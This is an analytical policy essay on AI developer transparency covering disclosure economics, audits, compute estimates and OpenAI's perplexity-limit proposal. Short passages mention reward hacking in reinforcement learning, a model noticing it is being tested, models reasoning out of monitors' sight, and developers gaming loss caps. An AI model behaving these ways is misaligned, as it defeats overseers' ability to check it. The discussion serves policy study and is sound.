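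An older SEC rule also offers some support. Since 1997 it has required companies to report, partly in numbers, their exposure to market risks such as interest rates, exchange rates and commodity prices. Several studies that Hope, Hu and Lu cite found that these disclosures helped explain how strongly a company's shares later responded to changes in those rates and prices. Another found that the figures were less useful because companies could leave out some of their exposures. AI developers could similarly report how often their safeguards fail, but unlike interest rates, these figures would need explanation, including who attacked the safeguards, how many attempts they made and what counted as a failure.

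Fixed templates can get companies to publish information they otherwise would not. For the 2024 edition of the transparency index, researchers asked companies to fill in a standard report instead of relying only on what was already public. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, according to Wan and colleagues. This was not an experiment, and companies that agreed to take part may have been unusually willing to answer, but direct questions do make omissions easier to notice.

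A template should standardize the questions without supplying the answers. If developers must report how many people outside the company tested a model and for how many hours, readers can compare developers. If regulators or consultants provide sample paragraphs about "robust external testing", developers will probably copy them. Developers would also need a separate space to describe dangers particular to their model, since a fixed list of questions can miss them.

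Penalties for vagueness are harder to design. The SEC has criticized generic risk factors for years, yet its staff write less often to companies whose language resembles that of their industry. A regulator could do better by requiring developers to revise any paragraph that would still be true if a competitor's name replaced their own. AI tools could apply this test cheaply to every filing. They could also help companies evade simpler tests by rewording a competitor's warning so that the two share few phrases, then adding names and dates from the company's other documents. The regulator would have to judge whether those details were relevant, and developers would dispute some of its judgments.

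Fines for breaking a commitment can make disclosures vaguer unless a regulator also sets a minimum level of detail, because the developer with the clearest promise faces the greatest legal risk. One solution would be to fine developers for omitting a required figure or knowingly misstating it, while protecting honest estimates that turn out wrong. A developer could then estimate the number of incidents expected next year without guaranteeing it. The safe harbour for company forecasts has a similar purpose, but it relies on "meaningful" warnings without defining the term, which encouraged companies to add more general text.

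Audits can address false statements, which better wording can't. They are less useful when statements are vague, because the minutes of one meeting may be enough to confirm that a developer "considered" pausing. Audits can also be narrow. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic's framework provided for outside reviews about once a year but limited them to whether the company had followed its procedures.

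California's new audit laws could reproduce the incentives of the safe harbour. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), an audit under the state's voluntary scheme will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a developer's liability in a later lawsuit. This gives developers a reason to seek an audit, but also to copy whatever language has already passed one. The state has time to guard against this. De Boer reports in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* that it has until May 1, 2027 to set its criteria for auditing organizations and until 2029 to get its registry of AI auditors fully operating. Governor Gavin Newsom has also asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory verification and on placing auditors inside companies. If the criteria required auditors to publish the figures they checked and their own estimate of the error in each, outsiders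 would get new information to forecast with, even when a developer's own report was vague.

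## Proprietary costs and what companies withhold

Vague wording can protect a company from lawsuits, but companies also cite competition as a reason for secrecy. A proprietary cost is the loss a company suffers when rivals use what it has disclosed. If this cost is high, companies will publish little unless a law requires it, and such a law may harm them. But a company can also cite competition to hide poor results, so regulators need a way to distinguish this from a legitimate concern about rivals.

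### Why silence should reveal bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that companies should end up publishing what they know even if no law requires it. Suppose each AI developer knows how well its safeguards work on a scale from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. It can publish its true score or say nothing, and it gains $1 million in business for each point outsiders think it scores. If every developer said nothing, outsiders would assume the average score of 50, so any developer above 50 would gain by publishing. Outsiders would then know that the silent developers score between 0 and 50 and assume 25, so everyone above 25 would publish too. This process, known as unraveling, continues until outsiders assume that any silent developer scores 0.

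Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a cost of disclosure stops the process partway. Suppose publishing costs a developer $10 million because rivals learn from it. If all developers below some threshold t stay silent, outsiders assume that they score t/2 on average. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so

t − 10 = t/2, which gives t = 20

The table below shows the same calculation for other costs. The last column is the average squared error of outsiders' estimates across all developers, counting the error as zero for those that publish.

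| Cost of publishing | Who stays silent | Score outsiders assume for them | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | No one | – | 0 |
| $10 million | Scores below 20 | 10 | 6.7 |
| $30 million | Scores below 60 | 30 | 180 |
| $50 million | Everyone | 50 | 833 |

Tripling the cost from $10 million to $30 million makes the error 27 times as large, because more developers stay silent and the silent developers' scores vary more. A law requiring everyone to publish would cut the error to zero in every row. The law would therefore add the most information where publishing hurts companies the most, so when companies truthfully complain about proprietary costs, that is no evidence that outsiders already know enough.

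Unraveling also requires that companies can't lie and that outsiders know what a company could have published. Outsiders often don't know whether an AI developer ran a particular test, so they can't tell a hidden bad result from a test that never happened.

Pressure to publish may lead a company to disclose an overall figure without a breakdown. *Discretionary Disclosure of Proprietary Information in a Multisegment Firm* models a company that competes in several markets. Unraveling still applies to the company-wide figure, but the company reports its segments together if they are similar enough and it would rather keep its information private. An AI developer might likewise publish an average safety score of 80 without revealing that it scored 95 on biology and 65 on cyber.

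### Hiding from competitors or from scrutiny

When American companies could still combine lines of business in their accounts, those worried about competitors would hide an unusually profitable business, since its profits might attract rivals. Managers worried about their own shareholders would hide an unusually weak business, especially if they were supporting it with money from elsewhere in the company. Economists call the losses shareholders suffer when managers put their own interests first "agency costs".

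Philip Berger and Rebecca Hann used this difference in a 2007 study. They examined segments that companies revealed only when SFAS 131, the 1997 segment-reporting standard, forced them to, and compared each segment's profits with the industry norm. Companies with high agency costs had tended to hide segments with abnormally low profits. The evidence that companies hid high profits from competitors was mixed. These results are in some tension with Botosan and Stanford's finding that companies had been hiding profitable segments.

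Confidential census data help to reconcile the two. Studies of SFAS 131 can detect only what companies eventually revealed, and many companies kept combining businesses under the new rule. Bens, Berger and Monahan (2011), in *Discretionary Disclosure in Financial Reporting*, used data on individual plants that companies had given to the US Census Bureau. They grouped each company's plants by detailed industry and checked whether each group appeared as a segment in the published accounts or was combined into a larger one. Companies that published several segments combined groups both to protect secrets and to avoid scrutiny. Companies that published only one segment showed no sign of avoiding scrutiny, which may be why Botosan and Stanford, who studied such companies, found no concealment of poor performance.

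Researchers could use this method to study AI developers. If California gave vetted researchers controlled access to developers' confidential summaries of risks from internal use of their models, the researchers could compare those summaries with the developers' public disclosures and publish the overall pattern without naming any developer.

Researchers can also test companies' motives by studying their lobbying. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Companies Lobby Against Mandatory Disclosure to Protect Proprietary Information?* (2022), the accounting scholar Ying Zhou describes her study of companies that opposed SFAS 131 on the grounds that it would help their competitors. These companies were profitable and growing, faced more competition than other companies, and were less likely to invest inefficiently, whereas companies using competition as an excuse should have been unprofitable or wasteful.

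Zhou then checked whether the harm the companies had predicted occurred. The FASB had weakened its proposal before adopting it, so some of the companies that lobbied could keep their old segments while others had to reveal more. Those that had to change their reports afterwards had slower sales growth and smaller profit margins than those that did not. The two groups had not been diverging before the rule. She found the same pattern among companies that had not lobbied themselves but whose industry associations had, and no effect in industries whose associations had not lobbied.

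This is good evidence that the objection was often sincere and correct, although companies that could keep their old segments may have differed in other ways. It does not justify trusting every company that lobbies. *Comments that Count* examined companies' letters to the SEC about proposed corporate governance rules. Most letters favoured management, and they often came from companies with weaker governance. When the SEC cited such a letter and changed a rule in management's favour, the company's share price fell. Managers' arguments may be less self-serving when they concern segment accounts, where the issue is competition, than when they concern oversight of the managers themselves. AI safety rules involve both competition and oversight.

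Changes in the law provide a cleaner test of whether companies react to proprietary costs. Courts in some American states have adopted the "inevitable disclosure doctrine", which can stop a former employee from joining a competitor if the new job would inevitably involve the old employer's secrets. *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure* found that companies responded by revealing less about who their customers were, especially in industries that new competitors could easily enter. This is probably because a company loses more by publishing a secret that would otherwise stay secret. California's courts have rejected the doctrine, and the state does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining competitors. AI researchers who change jobs there take a lot of knowledge with them, so publication probably gives away less than it would elsewhere.

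### What Korean manufacturers gained by withholding

The closest parallel to disclosing a breakdown of AI compute comes from a study of manufacturing cost disclosure in South Korea. Until 2003, listed companies had to publish a schedule dividing their manufacturing costs into raw materials, labour and overheads, with details under each. Hyundai's schedule revealed far more about its production than General Motors' annual report did. The regulator made the schedule optional in 2004, arguing that it contained proprietary information and would expose companies to too much legal risk under a planned expansion of shareholder lawsuits.

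Berger, Choi and Tomar (2019), in *Breaking it Down*, compared companies that stopped publishing the schedule with those that continued. Profitability rose by 1.6 percentage points at companies that stopped. Their productivity rose by 6–7% relative to companies that kept publishing, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Berger works. But an early version of the study also found that their shares became about 8.5% less liquid, meaning harder to trade without moving the price.

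Korean managers told Berger and colleagues how they used competitors' cost schedules. A company that found it was paying more than a rival for materials might look for cheaper suppliers, and one with higher labour costs might outsource work or move it abroad. An AI developer could use a rival's compute figures in the same way. If it learned that the rival used half its training compute for reinforcement learning, it might try the same split.

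Companies chose whether to withhold the schedule, so those with the most to protect probably stopped publishing it first. Berger and colleagues found that companies with unusual cost structures or large market shares were more likely to stop. The average company would presumably gain less from withholding it. Korea made ten other schedules optional at the same time, although the press and accountants paid most attention to this one.

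Berger and colleagues ran an experiment, which avoids self-selection but measures only what people say they would do. They asked 1,257 managers at listed American companies to divide a budget among cutting costs, developing products and other uses. Half of the managers first read about a hypothetical rule requiring a breakdown of costs. That half put almost 2% less into cutting costs, Chicago Booth reports, but no less into new products. If the same holds for AI, a developer that had to publish how it trains models efficiently might invest a little less in efficiency.

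A company's loss from disclosure is not necessarily a loss to society. Some of what the company loses goes to competitors that become more efficient, and some may go to customers through lower prices. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models lists more competition among the benefits of transparency. But faster copying could also spread dangerous AI capabilities sooner, so a regulator can't assume that rivals' gains benefit society.

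The details forecasters want may be the ones companies most want to protect. In *The Case for Breaking Out Labor Costs in Disclosure* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Yue Chen and three co-authors tested companies' complaint that the FASB's new expense-breakdown rule demands more detail about labour costs than investors need. They estimated wages from public employment records for about 25,000 company-years. Separating wages from other costs improved predictions modestly, and dividing wages by function improved them more. Research and development wages best predicted long-term revenue growth, and analysts forecast revenue less accurately when these wages were volatile. The new rule will not require companies to publish wages by function, and Chen and her co-authors did not measure what publishing them would cost companies.

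### Different motives call for different rules

If developers hide details mainly from competitors, a regulator can keep most of the benefit of disclosure by limiting who sees the details or delaying their release until they are out of date. But these protections help developers avoid the scrutiny the law is supposed to create if they are hiding poor safety results from customers, investors and officials. Concealing a bad result may serve the developer's shareholders, so it need not be an agency problem, in which managers act against shareholders' interests, but the public is still worse off.

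If a developer says it is withholding a figure because of competition, a regulator can test that explanation by asking it to show the figure to a confidential auditor or publish it once the model is obsolete. A developer that fears only rivals should be willing to do one of these. If it refuses both, it is harder to believe that competition is the whole reason. The test isn't conclusive, because a developer could reasonably worry that the auditor will leak the figure or that an old method is still useful. Officials could better judge the explanation if developers had to say which rival could use a figure, and how, instead of just calling it a trade secret.

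### Rivals, foreign competitors and attackers

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training compute, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". These facts are useful to outside forecasters, but some would help a rival more than others. A competitor can use a total compute figure to estimate roughly how much money and hardware went into a model, whereas it could learn from the training method how to build a similar model for less.

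Rivals also know some of this already, because they hire one another's staff and study one another's products. Goyal and colleagues note that people with ordinary paid access to a model can work out some of its characteristics, extract some of its training data, and train another model to imitate it. Publishing a fact that every leading developer has worked out but the public hasn't does little competitive harm and may help outsiders a great deal. However, regulators can't assume that rivals already know about a new method, and a developer will rarely volunteer that they know the information it wants to withhold.

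Advocates of mandatory disclosure also point out that disclosure harms each developer less when its competitors must disclose too, because each learns from the others. For example, if four equally advanced developers each reveal one useful fact, each learns three. But a developer that is far ahead reveals more than it learns, and all developers have less reason to make discoveries they must share. SFAS 131 also applied to all listed companies, and Zhou still found harm among those it forced to reveal more. However, many of those companies' competitors had nothing new to reveal, whereas frontier developers would all have to change their reports at once.

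Foreign competitors weaken the argument further, because a developer outside a law's reach can read what American companies publish without publishing anything itself. Chicago Booth reports that Berger, Choi and Tomar raise this possibility for manufacturing costs. The concern is greatest for technical details that would save a foreign developer time or money, and much smaller for counts of safeguard failures, which are of little help in training a model.

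Attackers could use that kind of information, though. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists among the risks of reporting that malicious actors might intercept the reports or that their intended readers might misuse them. An account of exactly how someone got past a safeguard is dangerous until the developer fixes the weakness, and a test report on biological weapons could reveal which steps a model helps with. A failure rate is much safer to publish, but if one developer's filter misses 12% of attacks and its competitors' miss 2%, attackers will know which model to try first. They could also find this out by trying all of them, so the published figure mostly saves them time.

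Risk data and training recipes are therefore different enough that a law can often require one without the other. Kolt and colleagues suggest that an incident report describe the hazardous use of a model without disclosing its architecture, training methods, compute or data. The distinction doesn't always hold, because, as they point out, a technique for aligning a model (making it behave as its developer intends) can both reduce risk and make the model more capable. The distinction also helps little with information about compute, which forecasters want but their scheme treats as commercially sensitive.

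### The dispute over independent reviews

The same disagreement has affected reports by outside evaluators. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what these evaluators could publish, because findings might reveal trade secrets. According to Radar Digital's summary of the story, *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information.

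A Russian-language summary, *OpenAI и Anthropic скрывают риски ИИ*, reports that the companies were considering having their own staff supervise evaluators and barring evaluators from working for several competing labs at once. It also describes researchers' concern that what companies consider trade secrets often overlaps with information about a model's risks and weaknesses.

The companies have a legitimate worry that an evaluator who works for two labs could carry secrets between them, even by accident. But a ban on working for several labs would make the labs harder to compare, and an evaluator with only one client has more reason to please it. A right to approve a whole report also goes well beyond what is needed to protect trade secrets. A company could protect a training method by removing the sentences that describe it, while a veto would let it block a report because the conclusion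 was unfavourable.

A company that wants a veto over reports may not use it to block unfavourable ones, but forecasters have to allow for the possibility. Suppose half of all reviews find a serious problem, and companies block half of those. Out of 100 reviews, the public would see 50 favourable reports and 25 unfavourable ones. Someone who took the published reports as a fair sample would conclude that a third of reviews find a serious problem, rather than half. If evaluators could publish the number of reports that companies blocked, readers could correct much of the error without learning any secrets.

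### Whether compulsory publication discourages testing

Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. The safeguard scores from the earlier example show how this could happen. Suppose publishing is free, but outsiders believe that half of all developers have never tested their safeguards. A developer with a bad result can stay silent and pass for one that hasn't run the test. In equilibrium, developers that have tested publish scores above about 41, and outsiders assume a score of about 41 for everyone else.

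Under this voluntary system, outsiders credit a developer that runs the test with about 59 points on average, because it can publish a good score and hide a bad one. They credit a developer that doesn't test with 41. If a law requires developers to publish any result they obtain, those that test get 50 on average. Those that don't test also get 50, because outsiders have no reason to think they are worse than average. The reputational reward for testing falls from about 17 points to zero.

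Developers have other reasons to test, such as finding faults before customers do, so few would stop testing altogether. They might instead choose easier tests or end them early. The obvious remedy is to require specific tests as well as disclosure of the results, and to set a minimum level of effort. The American laws name no tests, so developers can avoid the most revealing ones. Kolt and colleagues also suggest protecting developers from legal liability for what they report. This would reduce the legal risk of finding a problem, but customers could still react to it.

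### What forecasters lose under each compromise

Most proposals for reconciling disclosure with secrecy give the public less detail, later detail or none. They differ in which forecasts they make worse.

**Delaying disclosure** protects methods that soon become obsolete and gives developers time to fix weaknesses. Forecasters can still use the older data to estimate trends and score past predictions, but they lose a recent starting point. Suppose a developer's compute grows by a factor of two to four each year. A forecaster who knows this year's figure can predict that next year's will be two to four times as large. If the latest available figure is a year old, the forecaster has to extrapolate over two years, and the range widens to four to 16 times that figure. Delay is most harmful for warnings about an incident that could soon happen again at another developer.

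Reporting a range hides the exact value but shows its approximate size. If a developer reports only that a model used between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, a forecaster who guesses about 3.2 × 10²⁶ will be wrong by a factor of 3.2 at most. That may be accurate enough to compare the model with one from several years earlier. It is much less useful for tracking growth, because a developer could quadruple its compute from 2 × 10²⁶ to 8 × 10²⁶ without leaving the range. Halving the width of the range on a logarithmic scale would reduce the largest error to a factor of about 1.8.

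Pooled figures combine data from several developers. Suppose five developers have 20 incidents in a year, 16 at one company and one at each of the others. The pooled total is almost as useful as separate figures for forecasting next year's total, but it is very little help in forecasting which company will have the next incident, because a forecaster would have to guess four for each. Pooling also protects developers less from each other than from the public, since every developer can subtract its own incidents from the total. With only two developers in the pool, each could calculate the other's number exactly.

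Under **redaction with reasons**, a developer removes particular items but shows readers that something is missing. If it publishes eight passed tests and marks two results as redacted, a forecaster knows that between 80% and 100% of the tests passed. If it deletes both rows instead, the reader sees eight passes out of eight. The stated reason can also help, because a security exception suggests a different kind of missing information than a trade-secret exception does. Forecasters would benefit most if the state laws also required developers to report how many items they removed from each table.

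**Differential disclosure** gives different readers different information. Under Kolt and colleagues' proposed scheme, only governments receive details of how developers train and deploy models, including compute, data and upcoming training runs. Governments, independent experts and developers that contribute information themselves all receive test results and information about incidents, near misses and safeguards. Governments can restrict the most dangerous material further, for instance by sending information about biological risks only to a biosecurity agency. Reports to experts and other developers may omit the company's name. The scheme takes developers' commercial concerns seriously, and several of its designers worked at Google DeepMind.

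This answers most of the objections about rivals and attackers, provided the recipients can keep secrets and understand what they receive. Voluntary arrangements also depend on developers continuing to cooperate. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, would not get access to new models from the two companies. Anthropic had now declined twice in a month to submit a model.

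Auditors do not always need access to a model's internals. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit while varying how much of a model's internal calculations the auditor could see, how many questions it could ask, and how much computing power it had. Internal access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real answers for others. For estimating a model's bias between two groups, more questions and computing power helped more than internal access did. A developer that refuses to expose a model's internals might therefore let an auditor ask more questions and use more computing power instead, depending on what the auditor needs to find out.

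People with confidential access could still help public forecasters without revealing the evidence. A government agency or panel of experts that has read the confidential reports could publish its estimate of the probability that a developer will have a reportable incident within a year, or that a model will pass a given danger threshold. The public couldn't check the reasoning or combine the facts with its own research, but it could score the forecasts as the outcomes came in. After scoring enough of them, outsiders would have some idea of how far to trust the next forecast.

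## Compute disclosure and outside estimates

Developers of the most capable models rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it, mainly in two ways. One is to count the arithmetic. For each token of text (a word or part of a word), a model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust its parameters. This gives

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

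Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. For models that use only part of their network for each token, only the active parameters count.

The other way is to start from the hardware:

Training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Chips run below their peak speed because they spend part of the time waiting for data. Utilization is the share of peak speed they achieve. Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 35% utilization. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. An outsider might learn the number of chips from a news report but know only that utilization was between 25% and 45% and that training took 60 to 120 days. The total could be between 0.65 × 10²⁶ and 2.3 × 10²⁶, so the outsider couldn't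 tell whether the model exceeded the 10²⁶ threshold in the American laws.

### Epoch AI's estimates and their error

Epoch AI, a research organization, keeps a database of notable AI models, and its *Estimation* explains how staff fill in missing compute figures. They count training operations when they know enough about a model, because estimating compute from the hardware used usually requires a guess about utilization, the share of the chips' peak performance that the training run achieves. Utilization is typically 30–50% for large training runs.

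When a developer reveals too little for either method, Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores on each benchmark, using models with known compute, and reads off how much compute would normally produce the new model's scores. This works only if the developer uses compute about as efficiently as the developers of those other models. If it needs a third as much compute for the same scores, the estimate will be three times too high. Epoch AI tries to limit the problem by comparing models of similar efficiency. It also advises leaving these estimates out of any study of how compute relates to benchmark scores, since the reasoning would be circular.

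Epoch AI grades its confidence in each record, and each grade corresponds to a 90% interval. The last column shows each interval applied to the estimate of 1.4 × 10²⁶ from the example above.

| Grade | True value should lie within a factor of | Range for an estimate of 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 0.47 to 4.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Likely | 10 | 0.14 to 14 × 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | 31 | 0.045 to 43 × 10²⁶ |

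Epoch AI can give an estimate the top grade even if it has to guess the utilization. The estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. The top of a speculative range is nearly 1,000 times the bottom.

If these intervals are right, about nine in ten should contain the true figure. Checking this would require developers to publish the true figures later, and Epoch AI's account of its methods includes no such check. The intervals also can't show whether outsiders' estimates tend to be too high or too low.

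### What Anthropic disclosed

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which provided a partial check on outside estimates. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that many of the models took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

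Kaplan's explanation is that algorithms have improved very quickly and account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, even if it put no limits on the pace of its own research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need a great deal of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

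The disclosure led at least one outsider to revise his estimates in public. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations each. In the LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), he worked out how his assumptions would have to change if the true figure were a quarter of that. He reduced his guess for active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion, and for training tokens from 120 per parameter to 60. Under the counting formula, these changes lower the total from 3.0 × 10²⁶ to 0.73 × 10²⁶. He also concluded that Anthropic had probably trained the models with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. Chips typically process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast.

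Nesov also lowered his forecast of the compute a 2027 frontier model would need for initial pretraining, from about 6 × 10²⁷ operations to about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the model that Anthropic plans to start training in January.

Nesov, an informed outsider, revised his estimates by a factor of four because of a single sentence from Anthropic, but he had to guess which models it covered. Anthropic gave a ceiling for "most" of its models, and he thinks Mythos and Fable, its most capable lines, could have exceeded it. With a separate figure for each model, he could have seen how far off each estimate was. Without those figures, he may have changed some estimates that were already about right.

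Outsiders know more about a company's total spending than about its individual training runs. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a short analysis for Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. On the chips in the earlier example, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 79 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $160 million, or less than 2% of that quarter's spending. Anthropic could have made its largest run several times bigger or smaller without visibly changing the total.

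### Separating compute from algorithms

Forecasters often combine physical compute and algorithmic efficiency into one quantity called effective compute. If a developer doubles its physical compute and also finds methods that need half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute quadruples. Outsiders can roughly estimate the growth in effective compute from how quickly models improve. To find how much of it comes from algorithms, they have to divide that estimate by the growth in physical compute.

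Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that effective compute rises 30-fold in a year. Outsiders think physical compute rose fivefold, so they credit algorithms with the remaining factor of six. Physical compute actually only doubled, and algorithms provided a factor of 15. The table shows what each breakdown implies for the following year.

| Following year | Outsiders' forecast of growth | Actual growth |
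|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 30-fold | 30-fold |
| Physical compute stops growing | 6-fold | 15-fold |
| Algorithms stop improving | 5-fold | 2-fold |

The mistake does no harm while the trends in compute and algorithmic progress both continue, so outsiders could build up a good forecasting record with the wrong explanation. If compute were frozen, though, they would forecast 36-fold growth over two years when the true figure was 225-fold, and an official who relied on them would expect the freeze to provide far more time than it did. If algorithmic progress stalled instead, they would forecast too much growth.

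The example leaves out the compute that developers use to find better algorithms. A freeze on all of a company's compute would limit its experiments, so algorithmic progress would probably be less than 15-fold. A cap on the size of individual training runs would affect experiments much less.

If outsiders overestimate every model's compute by a factor of three, the error cancels when they calculate growth. But the split will be wrong if the size of the error changes over time, for example if they have good figures for 2023 models and overestimate 2026 models. This could easily happen, because developers used to publish more about their models and because estimates based on test scores get worse as developers become more efficient.

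Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made one of the main attempts to measure algorithmic progress from outside. They began with a scale of capability that doesn't use compute at all:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which let them compare models that had no benchmark in common. Algorithmic progress is then the rate at which the compute needed for a given level of capability falls.

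*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on what might follow human-level AI, reports Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress as about sixfold a year. Ho and colleagues describe their results as higher than those of earlier studies but broadly consistent with them. Their capability scale doesn't require compute figures, but calculating the rate of algorithmic progress does, so any errors in compute estimates carry over into that rate. If outsiders overestimated the compute of recent models more than that of older ones, the true rate was higher than Ho and colleagues calculated.

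Other forecasts also depend on the rate of algorithmic progress. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies annual growth of 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and threefold from algorithms to get 11-fold growth in effective compute, which it rounds down to tenfold. Replacing the threefold rate with Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate would give more than 22-fold growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two- to sixfold for algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress to algorithms. In the example, algorithms account for 80% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, but the outsiders attribute 53% to them.

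### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Developers could also publish a measure of what their compute and algorithms achieve together. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, also called the loss:

Log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

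where p is the probability that the model gave to each of the N tokens that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69, and one that gave it 80% would have 0.22. Lower is better.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures back to GPT-3.5 and suggested that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. He acknowledged that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more important.

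The new data let outsiders see a change they could not have measured before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the research organization METR, fitted a trend to OpenAI's released models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

The assumed pace makes a large difference to an extrapolation. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is at 0.761. A released model would reach 0.70 in about five months at the recent pace, but in almost three years at the earlier pace. The recent trend covers less than a year, though. Don't Worry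 About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

It is also unclear what capabilities a model with a given loss will have. 机器之心 reports that Cotra and colleagues found no matching acceleration in a broad index of capabilities. In his reply, Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but listed three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

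The measure doesn't capture reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The table pairs each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' approach. The two companies measured loss on different text, so only comparisons within a company are meaningful.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
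| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. A limit based only on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

Kaplan also argues that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no effect on sales, because customers don't pay for a low loss. They could, for example, change how training ends or train the model partly for some other objective. A developer that wanted to score worse on a capability index would have to weaken its product or lie about the results.

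His remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to pursue the points instead of the intended goal. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the ones with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with misbehavior scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, since Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to notice that it was being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that stronger pretraining lets models do more of their reasoning without writing it down where monitors could read it.

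Davidmanheim notes that perplexity per token is hard to compare across companies, because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the figure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could solve this fairly easily by testing every company's models on a shared dataset. They are more concerned about manipulation. A model that gives zero probability to the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary English text but could still be extremely capable. A company could also keep discovering better algorithms without using them, then advance very quickly once the limit ended. They still favour the proposal as part of a broader set of limits.

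Most of these objections apply less to publishing loss than to capping it. Without a cap, a developer has little reason to make its loss look worse, and forecasters can follow one company's progress even if they can't compare it with another's. Loss would be especially useful alongside compute, because outsiders need both to measure gains in training efficiency. If a new model matched an older one's loss on the same text using a third of the pretraining compute, they would know that pretraining had become about three times as efficient.

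### The most useful breakdown

A company's compute goes into pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments and running finished models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every workload with its purpose and chip-hours, and publish the totals. In the paper's example, a company that is not slowing down uses 66% of its compute for research to improve capabilities, while one that is slowing down uses 20% for this and 51% for serving customers.

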